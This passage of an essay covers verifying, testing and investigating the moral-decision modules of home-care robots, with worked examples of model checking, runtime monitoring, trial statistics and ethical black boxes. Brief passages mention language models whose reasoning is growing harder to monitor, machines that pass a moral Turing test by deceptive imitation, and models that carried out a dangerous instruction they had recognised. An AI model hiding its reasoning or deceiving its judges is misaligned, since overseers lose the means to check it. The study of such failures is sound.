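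Restricting the checker to comparisons that can't form a cycle solved this problem, and the property then passed in about three days. Assuming there are no cycles is reasonable for this robot, which compares distances and times. If one spot is farther from danger than a second, and the second is farther than a third, the first is farther than the third.

A small change to the rules could break it, however. Suppose a robot must stop the resident from reaching an icy balcony and can stand in any of three places. The nearest is 1 metre away and would keep her 1 metre from the ice, the middle one is 2 metres away and would keep her 1.2 metres from it, and the farthest is 3 metres away and would keep her 1.4 metres from it. A designer decides that differences of less than 30 centimetres in her distance from the ice don't matter and that the shorter walk should settle a tie. The robot then prefers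 the nearest place to the middle one, and the middle one to the farthest, because the walk is shorter. But it prefers the farthest to the nearest, because the farthest keeps her 40 centimetres farther from the ice. The robot has no best option, so it fails to stop her from going out onto the balcony.

Bremner's module avoids this cycle because it treats two tasks as equally safe only if both meet a fixed threshold. The designer's rule sounds just as sensible, and few people would notice the cycle by reading the rule.

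### The checked model and the running code

AJPF checked a model built from the Python rules, not the Python program itself, so the result depends on the translation being faithful. The group had to decide what each step of their Python library means in the model, because the library has no formal definition. They recommend building a checker that works on Python directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on how to argue that a system is safe enough to use, also lists the match between the verified model and the real system among the things that determine how much a proof is worth.

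The most important omission from the proofs is the calculation of which task is safer. The checker tries every answer that code could give, without running it, and examines what the module does next. If a programmer had typed "less than" for "greater than" when comparing the human's distance from danger, the robot would have preferred to leave the human in more danger, and all the proofs would still have passed.

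Such a slip is easy to make, and the paper contains one. The text uses a symbol to mean that one task is preferable to another, but the formal definition makes that task the worse one. Under that definition, the robot should favour tasks that leave the human close to danger. The robots behaved correctly in the trials, so the mistake was presumably only in the written definition.

The properties themselves also need careful checking. The printed formula for the third law swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger. As a result, it covers only cases where the module chose a task although another would have kept the human safer. The first law already rules out those cases, so a checker would accept the formula without testing the third law. Engineers can catch such empty results by also using the checker to find a run in which the formula's condition is true.

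### Acting for the right reasons

Bremner and colleagues hold that a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it will always do the right thing. The second claim is hard to dispute, since a detector can always miss somebody.

The checker compares the robot's choices with the rules in its module, so it can show only that the robot acts for the reasons its programmers gave it, not that those reasons are right. A smart home described by Dennis and Fisher shows how much the programmers' reasons can differ from the right ones.

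The home's software could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It checked its options against the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. They then considered a fire after dark, when people can't see to get out unless the lights are on. The lights were therefore a bad effect used as the means to safety, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

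The software had followed its beliefs exactly. Each belief looks sensible by itself, and a family asked to approve the list would probably have done so. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that verification is still needed even when the people affected have approved the beliefs. They now lean towards attaching the −1 to the electricity used, which results from switching on the lights but doesn't help anyone to leave. Whether the family gets out depends on this change of wording, which they would hardly notice.

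They recommend checking two kinds of property. The first kind concerns the reasoning mechanism, for instance that it always picks the least unethical option according to its own rules. Dennis and colleagues had already proved this for Ethan, the aircraft program that ranks plans by the principles they break. The second kind concerns scenarios in which people agree on the right answer. For an emergency landing, the checker tried every combination of four possible sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. For the smart home, the property was that it evacuates whenever there is a fire, day or night.

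Scenario checks come closer than any other proof to showing that the module's beliefs are morally right. They would expose the fault in the smart home before anyone used it. But they can only test the beliefs against judgements that people have already made, and someone must first think to include a scenario such as the fire.

### Rules that change with the situation

The right answer in a scenario can depend on the time of day or on who is at home. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues attach a condition to each group of moral settings, and the program applies a group only while its condition is true. Their simplest example is a program that decides whether to switch off a light. Having the light off is always worth +1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are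 asleep. The program leaves the light on in the evening, when switching it off scores −9, and switches it off at night, when doing so scores +1.

In the full system, called Juno, the program returns to a default set of values at every cycle and then applies the changes for each situation that currently holds. This prevents settings from a past situation, such as a fire drill last week, from affecting tonight's decisions.

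Juno requires any two situations that can hold at once to be consistent, meaning they must not give different values to the same thing. Suppose the household gives waking the resident a value of −5 at night and 0 in an emergency. An emergency at two in the morning falls under both settings, so they fail the test. Someone then has to resolve the conflict while everyone is calm, for instance by limiting the first setting to nights without an emergency. The test doesn't help with that decision, and the group leaves conflicts between situations for later work.

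Juno was tested on a simulated home that can turn on the lights, start a games console or evacuate the occupants. One version chose the action with the best total value. Another first ruled out any action that uses people as a means to a goal unless they also benefit from that goal. This version would start the console to quiet noisy children so that a parent could wrap the children's presents, but not so that the parent could watch television.

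For both versions, AJPF proved that if the program believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The proof covers every order in which the situations can change. The checker can repeat the proof whenever a household adjusts its settings, and if the new settings fail, a counterexample will show the exact circumstances in which they do.

Here, "believes" means that a smoke detector has worked, and "tries" means that the program has issued the command, whether or not anyone leaves. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a program that issued the command an hour later would also pass. The designers could replace "eventually" with "at its next decision", which is stricter and which a checker can also handle.

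Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could check itself against standard scenarios while running, and raise an alarm if the new values contradict them. A check that takes three days would be too slow for this, but a short list of scenarios with few inputs could be quick enough.

### Monitors that run with the robot

Some assumptions behind a proof can be checked only in the flat where the robot works. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that writes these assumptions as a formal description of which events may occur and in what order. From this description, software generates both the environment for the model checker and a runtime monitor, a small program that checks events while the robot is working. If events depart from the description, the monitor reports that the robot is operating in an unverified state.

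The proofs for the robot in the flat might assume that only one person uses the bathroom at a time. If the sister comes in to help the resident wash her hair, the proofs no longer apply, though nothing has gone wrong yet. The robot could respond by staying outside and asking before it does anything else. The designers should verify that response too, because the robot will need it when the other guarantees no longer hold.

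Monitoring is also the most developed way of checking programs that use language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that only monitoring had proven use in real products. However, a monitor's guarantees cover only the next step or the next few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably make tasks end safely. A monitor needs access to the robot's plan to avoid this familiar weakness of judging actions one at a time.

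### A limit that no checker can remove

The modules described so far are easy to check because they receive a limited set of inputs and their rules contain no loops. A planner that writes its own programs is much harder to check, even with unlimited computing time.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that has to approve programs by reading their code. The rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm this by running it. But no method that relies on checkable evidence can approve every program that obeys the rule without also approving one that breaks it.

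The argument uses a program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finishes. The program is harmless if and only if it never finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Approving this program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved in November 2026.

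Obligations are harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every request, a checker can't always confirm either that it obeys or that it disobeys, because an answer that hasn't come yet may still come. A time limit makes all these rules checkable, but for some programs the checker can do little better than run them for almost the whole time.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversarial cases, not typical ones. A robot's gatekeeper can also reject any program containing a loop with no fixed limit. This would reject some harmless programs, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but a robot doesn't need programs like that for tasks such as fetching a towel.

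### Proofs written by machines

Proofs have become much easier to produce since Bremner's group waited three days for a result. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a model of one type of processor running Linux.

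In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described a larger project at Google, in which AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, and a computer has checked it.

The same methods could remove several of the difficulties described above, although neither project involved a robot. Both projects worked on compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. A proof at that level would cover the calculation of which task is safer, so a reversed comparison would no longer go undetected. A written proof can also cover any number of tasks at once, because it relies on the fact that the comparisons have no cycles instead of a search through 200 trillion combinations. And if proofs take little effort to produce, an engineer can write a new one each time the household changes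 a belief.

People still have to state what the machine should prove. The Signal proofs assume that about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's behavior are correct. That is one unproved line for every 250 lines of proof, an excellent ratio, but an error in those lines could make the whole proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Both work for a company that sells verification, but the smart home example supports their argument.

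If the specification for the bathroom forbids the robot to enter while the world model marks the room as occupied, a machine can probably prove that the module complies, but the proof doesn't show whether anyone is actually inside. If the specification instead forbids entry while a person is inside, the proof has to assume that the detector never misses anyone, yet the detector described earlier misses one occupied bathroom in 20.

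A proof also cannot show that the module's decisions are morally right. Even if a machine had proved that the smart home obeyed its principle of double effect, the family would still have been inside in the dark. Having a language model write the specification from the household's own words is not enough either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that such translations usually have correct syntax but much less often have the correct meaning, and warns that verification built on them can give false assurance.

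Machines can still help people find out what they have asked for. Tolmach and Klaus regard combining AI with formal methods as an excellent way to find bugs, because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about their assumptions. For a moral-belief module, the software that checks a new belief for conflicts could present the strangest cases to the household as plain questions that anyone can answer, such as "If there is a fire at night, the house will not evacuate. Is that what you want?"

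## Testing the robot with the module in place

Even if the household has approved the beliefs and an engineer has proved that the module follows them, someone has to test the whole robot, including its detectors, planner and motors, to find out how often it will act on a mistaken world model. For example, the robot might knock on the bathroom door, wait a minute, hear nothing and go in because its world model places the resident inside, when the person in the bath is actually her sister, wearing headphones. The proof would still be sound, because the module followed its beliefs and the error was in the world model.

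### What counts as a correct answer

The tester must decide whether that visit counts as a failure. One option is to judge the robot's behaviour against the written specification, given who was actually in the room. The new belief treats silence as danger only when the resident is inside, so by this standard the visit was a failure. The standard is easy to apply, and a program can use it to score thousands of simulated runs, but it can't expose a bad belief. The smart home that ruled out evacuating a family after dark because lighting uses electricity would have passed.

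Another standard is agreement with experts, which the Andersons used in their ethical Turing test. According to *GENETH*, a machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match those of an ethicist. The program they tested gave the majority's answer to every question, so no program could have scored higher than the 88% agreement described earlier. The remaining 12% is entirely due to disagreement among the ethicists.

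The ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions. For the other 11, the published counts imply that one ethicist dissented on five questions and two dissented on six. Two ethicists picked at random would therefore have agreed on only 80% of the questions. A tester needs that figure to interpret a score of 88%, which would be poor if the experts nearly always agreed.

Public judgement is a third standard. It includes the views of people who will live with robots, but a large sample can share a prejudice, as Delphi's systematic biases suggest. A majority of strangers also has no special right to decide whether a robot may see the sister in the bath.

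In the Andersons' analysis, two people may disagree about a case because they notice different features, rate the same feature differently, or give it a different weight. If one person thinks the sister is in danger and the other knows about the headphones, better information will settle the disagreement. Someone will have to decide what the robot should do if both know about the headphones and one still thinks it should check on her.

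It makes sense to score the robot against the written specification, and to ask experts and the public to look for mistakes in the specification. Testers should report disputed cases separately. In those cases, the household may decide that the robot should ask a person, and the robot then fails the test if it decides alone.

### Moral Turing tests

The Andersons took inspiration from Allen, Varner and Zinser, who discussed a moral Turing test in 2000. In that test, a judge talks about morality with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The Andersons compared answers instead of asking a judge to identify the machine.

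Critics object that the original test rewards imitation. A machine could deceive the judge by repeating what decent people say, or reach acceptable answers through bad reasoning. To pass, it might even have to behave worse than it could, because people get tired and favour their relatives, and a robot that never did either might give itself away. *The Moral Turing Test* (Antipov, 2025) also lists imitation and an "absence of understanding" among the limits of such tests.

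Comparing answers avoids the guessing game but still tests only the machine's answers, not its actions. The language models that recognised a dangerous household instruction and then carried it out would have done well on a written test.

The critics propose verification instead, in a broader sense than formal proof. They want designers to build robots with reasoning that people can inspect and that reliably predicts what the robots do. A tester can measure this by reading the robot's beliefs and world model before each run and writing down what it should do. If the robot often does something else, its visible reasoning isn't a good guide to its behaviour.

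### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed violations | Share of the situations calling for the module to intervene in which the robot still breaks a belief |
| False vetoes | Share of permitted actions that the module blocks |
| Lost task performance | Errands completed with the module off, minus errands completed with it on |
| Delay | Extra time per decision, both on average and in the slowest 1% of cases |
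| Quality of explanations | Share of explanations that survive a replay, and share that residents understand |

Any report should include both kinds of error together, because a robot can avoid intruding on anyone by never leaving its charger. Failing to meet an obligation also counts as an error. If the resident falls and the robot stays on its charger, the robot has committed a missed violation of the belief about helping people in danger.

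The module's longest decision times matter more than its average. A module that usually takes a tenth of a second but sometimes takes ten seconds will have a low average, and the robot may still reach the icy balcony too late.

A replay can show whether an explanation is true. Suppose the robot says it stayed out of the bathroom because the light was on. The tester switches the light off in the simulator and runs the scene again. If the robot still stays out, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. Perhaps the robot had also detected running water, which would have been enough by itself to keep it out. A good explanation mentions both reasons, so the tester should remove every stated reason before the replay. Jahn and colleagues plan to study the quality of GRACE's justifications.

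### From the module to the flat

The easiest tests to run use the module alone. A program gives it thousands of invented world models and proposed actions, then compares its verdicts with the specification. The most useful cases fall just on either side of a boundary, such as 59 and 61 seconds of silence. Proofs can cover the same verdicts more thoroughly, but tests also run code that a proof may leave out, such as the code that calculates which task is safer.

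The next step is to run the whole control software in simulation, with the module on and then off, in the same generated scenarios. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared the versions of their rescue vehicle this way, so that no version had easier layouts than the others. They recorded assigned rescues, total rescues, norm violations and time.

The robot needs to be tested both with and without the module, because a more capable robot may commit fewer violations either way. Jahn and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most AI safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, so they don't measure safety separately from it.

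The tester should compare the runs scenario by scenario. Suppose 1,000 simulated errands give these results:

| | Module on: no violation | Module on: violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Module off: no violation** | 895 | 5 |
| **Module off: violation** | 96 | 4 |

The module reduced violations from 100 to nine, which is a good result. But five of those nine happened only with the module on. In those runs, the robot may have waited outside the bathroom as instructed and blocked the doorway when the resident needed to get out. The totals don't show these five violations, and the designers can't fix them without knowing about them.

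The scoring program must use the simulator's facts, because a robot that fails to detect the sister will not record that it intruded on her. In the rescue study, the versions with a prohibition never entered a hazard zone, but the vehicle's map contained no errors. The experiment therefore tested whether the vehicle obeyed the rule, but did not test how well a real vehicle would recognise a hazard.

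Testers have to introduce sensor faults on purpose, for example by freezing the camera image, muting the microphone, drawing the shower curtain, or leaving the world model ten minutes out of date. Ten such faults make 45 pairs, so testing every fault and every pair in 1,000 scenarios takes 55,000 runs. Pairs matter because one cause can produce two faults at once, as when a power cut disables both the light sensor and the door sensor. Testers measure how much violations increase and check whether the robot detects the fault and switches to a safer procedure.

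Testers then use physical trials to check the simulator. In the NAO trials described earlier, Bremner and colleagues tracked both robots with four cameras and reflective markers, updating their positions 30 times a second. The trials therefore tested the robot's decisions with far better information about people's whereabouts than a home-care robot would have. Trials in a mock flat should use only the robot's own sensors, with dressed volunteers behind the shower curtain. If the detector misses 12% of the volunteers and the simulator was set to 5%, the testers need to correct the simulator and repeat the earlier runs.

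The last step is limited use under supervision. The robot might work in one flat, in the daytime, with a carer present and no permission to lift anyone. The household and the manufacturer should agree beforehand on what would end the trial, because they may be tempted to excuse the first intrusion as bad luck. They also need to count the times the carer steps in, because a violation the carer prevents is still a failure of the robot.

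### Zero violations in 1,000 trials

Suppose the robot completes 1,000 trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If *p* were 0.3%, the probability of a clean result would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be even lower. Statisticians therefore put the rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For large numbers of trials, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

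| Trials without a violation | Highest rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The first two rows show the limits of robot demonstrations, which often consist of one to five runs. So few runs can establish that a design works at all, but not how reliable it is.

A clean result in 1,000 trials is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.3%. If 50,000 of these robots each make 20 comparable decisions a day, a million in total, that rate would produce 3,000 violations a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the manufacturer would need about three million clean trials to show that it is below one a day for the whole fleet.

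The figure also applies to the robot as a whole, not to the module alone. If the robot would have committed a violation without the module in only 100 of the 1,000 scenarios, the other 900 provide no evidence of how well the module prevents violations. A test with no violations would then put the module's own miss rate below about 3%.

Trials are often less independent than they seem. A thousand scenarios generated from 20 floor plans may all omit the same situation, such as a bathroom with two doors. Repairs create a similar problem. If the robot fails twice, the developers fix both faults, and the same 1,000 scenarios then run without failure, the 0.3% figure no longer applies and the developers need to test the robot on new scenarios.

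Rare situations are harder still to test. If the resident faints with the shower running on one errand in 10,000, 1,000 random trials have a 90% chance of missing it, yet the fleet would meet it about 100 times a day. Testers should therefore write such cases deliberately, although they can do this only for situations that somebody has thought of. They should also report a separate result for each kind. For example, 300 trials of fainting in the shower without a violation put the violation rate in that situation below about 1%.

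### The ethical black box

Some failures will appear only in people's homes. Investigators of these failures could use the robot flight recorder that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). Winfield and Jirotka argue that it is critical for finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that people are unlikely to trust robots without this transparency. The recorder can be software, and in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes starting to write one and calls the idea "very simple".

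Bremner and colleagues built a version into their ethical layer. With a time stamp on every entry, it records:

- where the robots and objects are
- the tasks that the layer considered
- each task's scores, such as how close it would bring the human to danger
- the beliefs, rules and comparisons that led to the choice
- the task that the layer sent to the robot

With a record like this, an investigator could work out why the robot walked in on the sister. They would find the entry for that minute, compare the world model with the raw sensor readings, and replay them through the version of the module that was running at the time. The result would suggest which part of the robot was responsible.

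| What the investigator finds | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| The world model placed the resident in the bathroom, but it was her sister | Detection |
| The world model was right, and the beliefs allowed the robot in | The beliefs |
| The world model was right, the beliefs forbade entry, and the module allowed it | The module's code |
| The module blocked the action, but the robot went in anyway | The connection to the motors |

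The investigator finds that the fault was in detection. Changing the robot's moral beliefs would not have helped, and might have kept the robot out on a day when the resident really had fainted.

The RoboTIPS study is developing the black box for social robots. In it, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe using the recorded data as one part of a wider investigation. In such an investigation, the sister could explain that she always wears headphones in the bath, which no sensor recorded.

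Someone also has to control access to the recorded data. Bremner and colleagues point out that makers of partly autonomous cars have let only their own experts examine the data. They want outsiders to have access too, and think the benefit outweighs fears about liability. In a bathroom, however, recording may itself invade people's privacy. Storing only "one person, in the bath" protects the sister, but then nobody can check whether the detector was right. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the images and overwrite them after a day unless someone reports an incident.

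A language model's written reasoning is a weaker record because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what that reasoning shows (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), used 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The black box of a robot that uses a language model should therefore store the model's inputs and commands as well as its comments.

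### Who answers for a mistake

Sandewall asked how society should treat harm caused by a robot's moral decision. Society could regard the harm as an accident of nature, or hold the designer, the owner or the robot responsible.

Holding the robot responsible makes little sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield uses the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines. The highest class is full ethical agents, which can make moral judgements and justify them, and its only known members are "adult humans of sound mind". Winfield puts his own robot one class lower, among machines that can reason about ethics, but also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow the harm-minimising rules its programmers wrote and can't justify its decisions afterwards. A robot with a language model can now produce a justification on request, but it still can't compensate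 the sister.

It is also unconvincing to call the harm an accident of nature, at least when the robot has been tested. A manufacturer that sells 50,000 robots after 1,000 trials without a violation has accepted the possibility of thousands of violations a day. It could have calculated that risk, even though it may not know which flat will be affected next.

The black box helps to divide responsibility among the people who made, approved and used the robot. The manufacturer should answer for a bad detector, and whoever signed a bad belief should answer for that. If the resident switched off the door sensor because its light annoyed her, she may share the responsibility, provided that someone had told her what the sensor was for.

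The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. But an invasion of privacy alone isn't grounds for a claim under the directive, so the sister would have to rely on other laws.

### Situations nobody predicted

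Sandewall's most difficult question is how anyone can know that a robot meant for unpredictable situations will do good in them.

No test can fully establish how the robot will cope with unfamiliar situations, but testers can measure how well it handles some of them. They can ask people who had no part in writing the beliefs to invent a new kind of problem, such as a gas leak, and keep it secret from the developers. If the robot makes four times as many mistakes with the new problems as with familiar ones, its ordinary results are a poor guide to how it will perform in a flat. Testers can also count how often it asks for help when it needs it. Repeating the exercise with ten kinds of problem would give much better evidence than using ten versions of the gas leak.

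Sandewall also worried that a system with limited morality might be worse than one with none. Comparing the robot with the module on and off partly addresses this. In the example above, the module prevented 96 violations and caused five, so it did more good than harm unless the five were far more serious. The tester has to compare severity as well as numbers, because one person trapped in a smoky bathroom would outweigh a great many embarrassing moments.

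A carer who hears that the robot has moral beliefs may stop checking on the resident. A simulation without a carer in it can't measure this, but during supervised use, researchers could compare how often carers check on the resident before and after the module is switched on.

Limited morality is most dangerous when the robot can act on its own initiative. Sandewall imagined a robot with too much morality and autonomy for its common sense, which watches public spaces and can report people or send in a task force when it predicts that something bad is about to happen. A module that can only veto would have far fewer chances to harm a stranger, although it could still leave the resident without her tablets. Testers should therefore require more evidence before letting a robot act on its own initiative than before letting it refuse an errand.

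### What the rules require

Three sets of rules bear directly on a robot like this one.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that was still in development when Bremner and colleagues wrote about it, has now been published. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, including users and accident investigators. A manufacturer can use it to state how much the resident will be able to find out about the robot's decisions. The standard is voluntary, and a robot can be completely transparent even if its moral beliefs are terrible.

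BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, much as they look for physical ones, and reduce the risks. It doesn't contain a list of correct moral beliefs.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is mainly meant to prevent machines from injuring people. Manufacturers must assess their machines' risks to health and safety, including those from behaviour that develops after the machine goes on sale. An independent body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. The regulation also requires records of certain safety-related software decisions, which would provide part of what a black box stores.

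None of the three certifies that a robot's moral beliefs are correct. Suppose the home-care robot tells the sister about every tablet the resident refuses. It could still explain this clearly, keep excellent records and never hurt anyone. A designer following BS 8611 should identify the loss of privacy as a hazard, but might decide that the medical benefit justifies it. The resident might disagree, and a certificate wouldn't show which of them was right.
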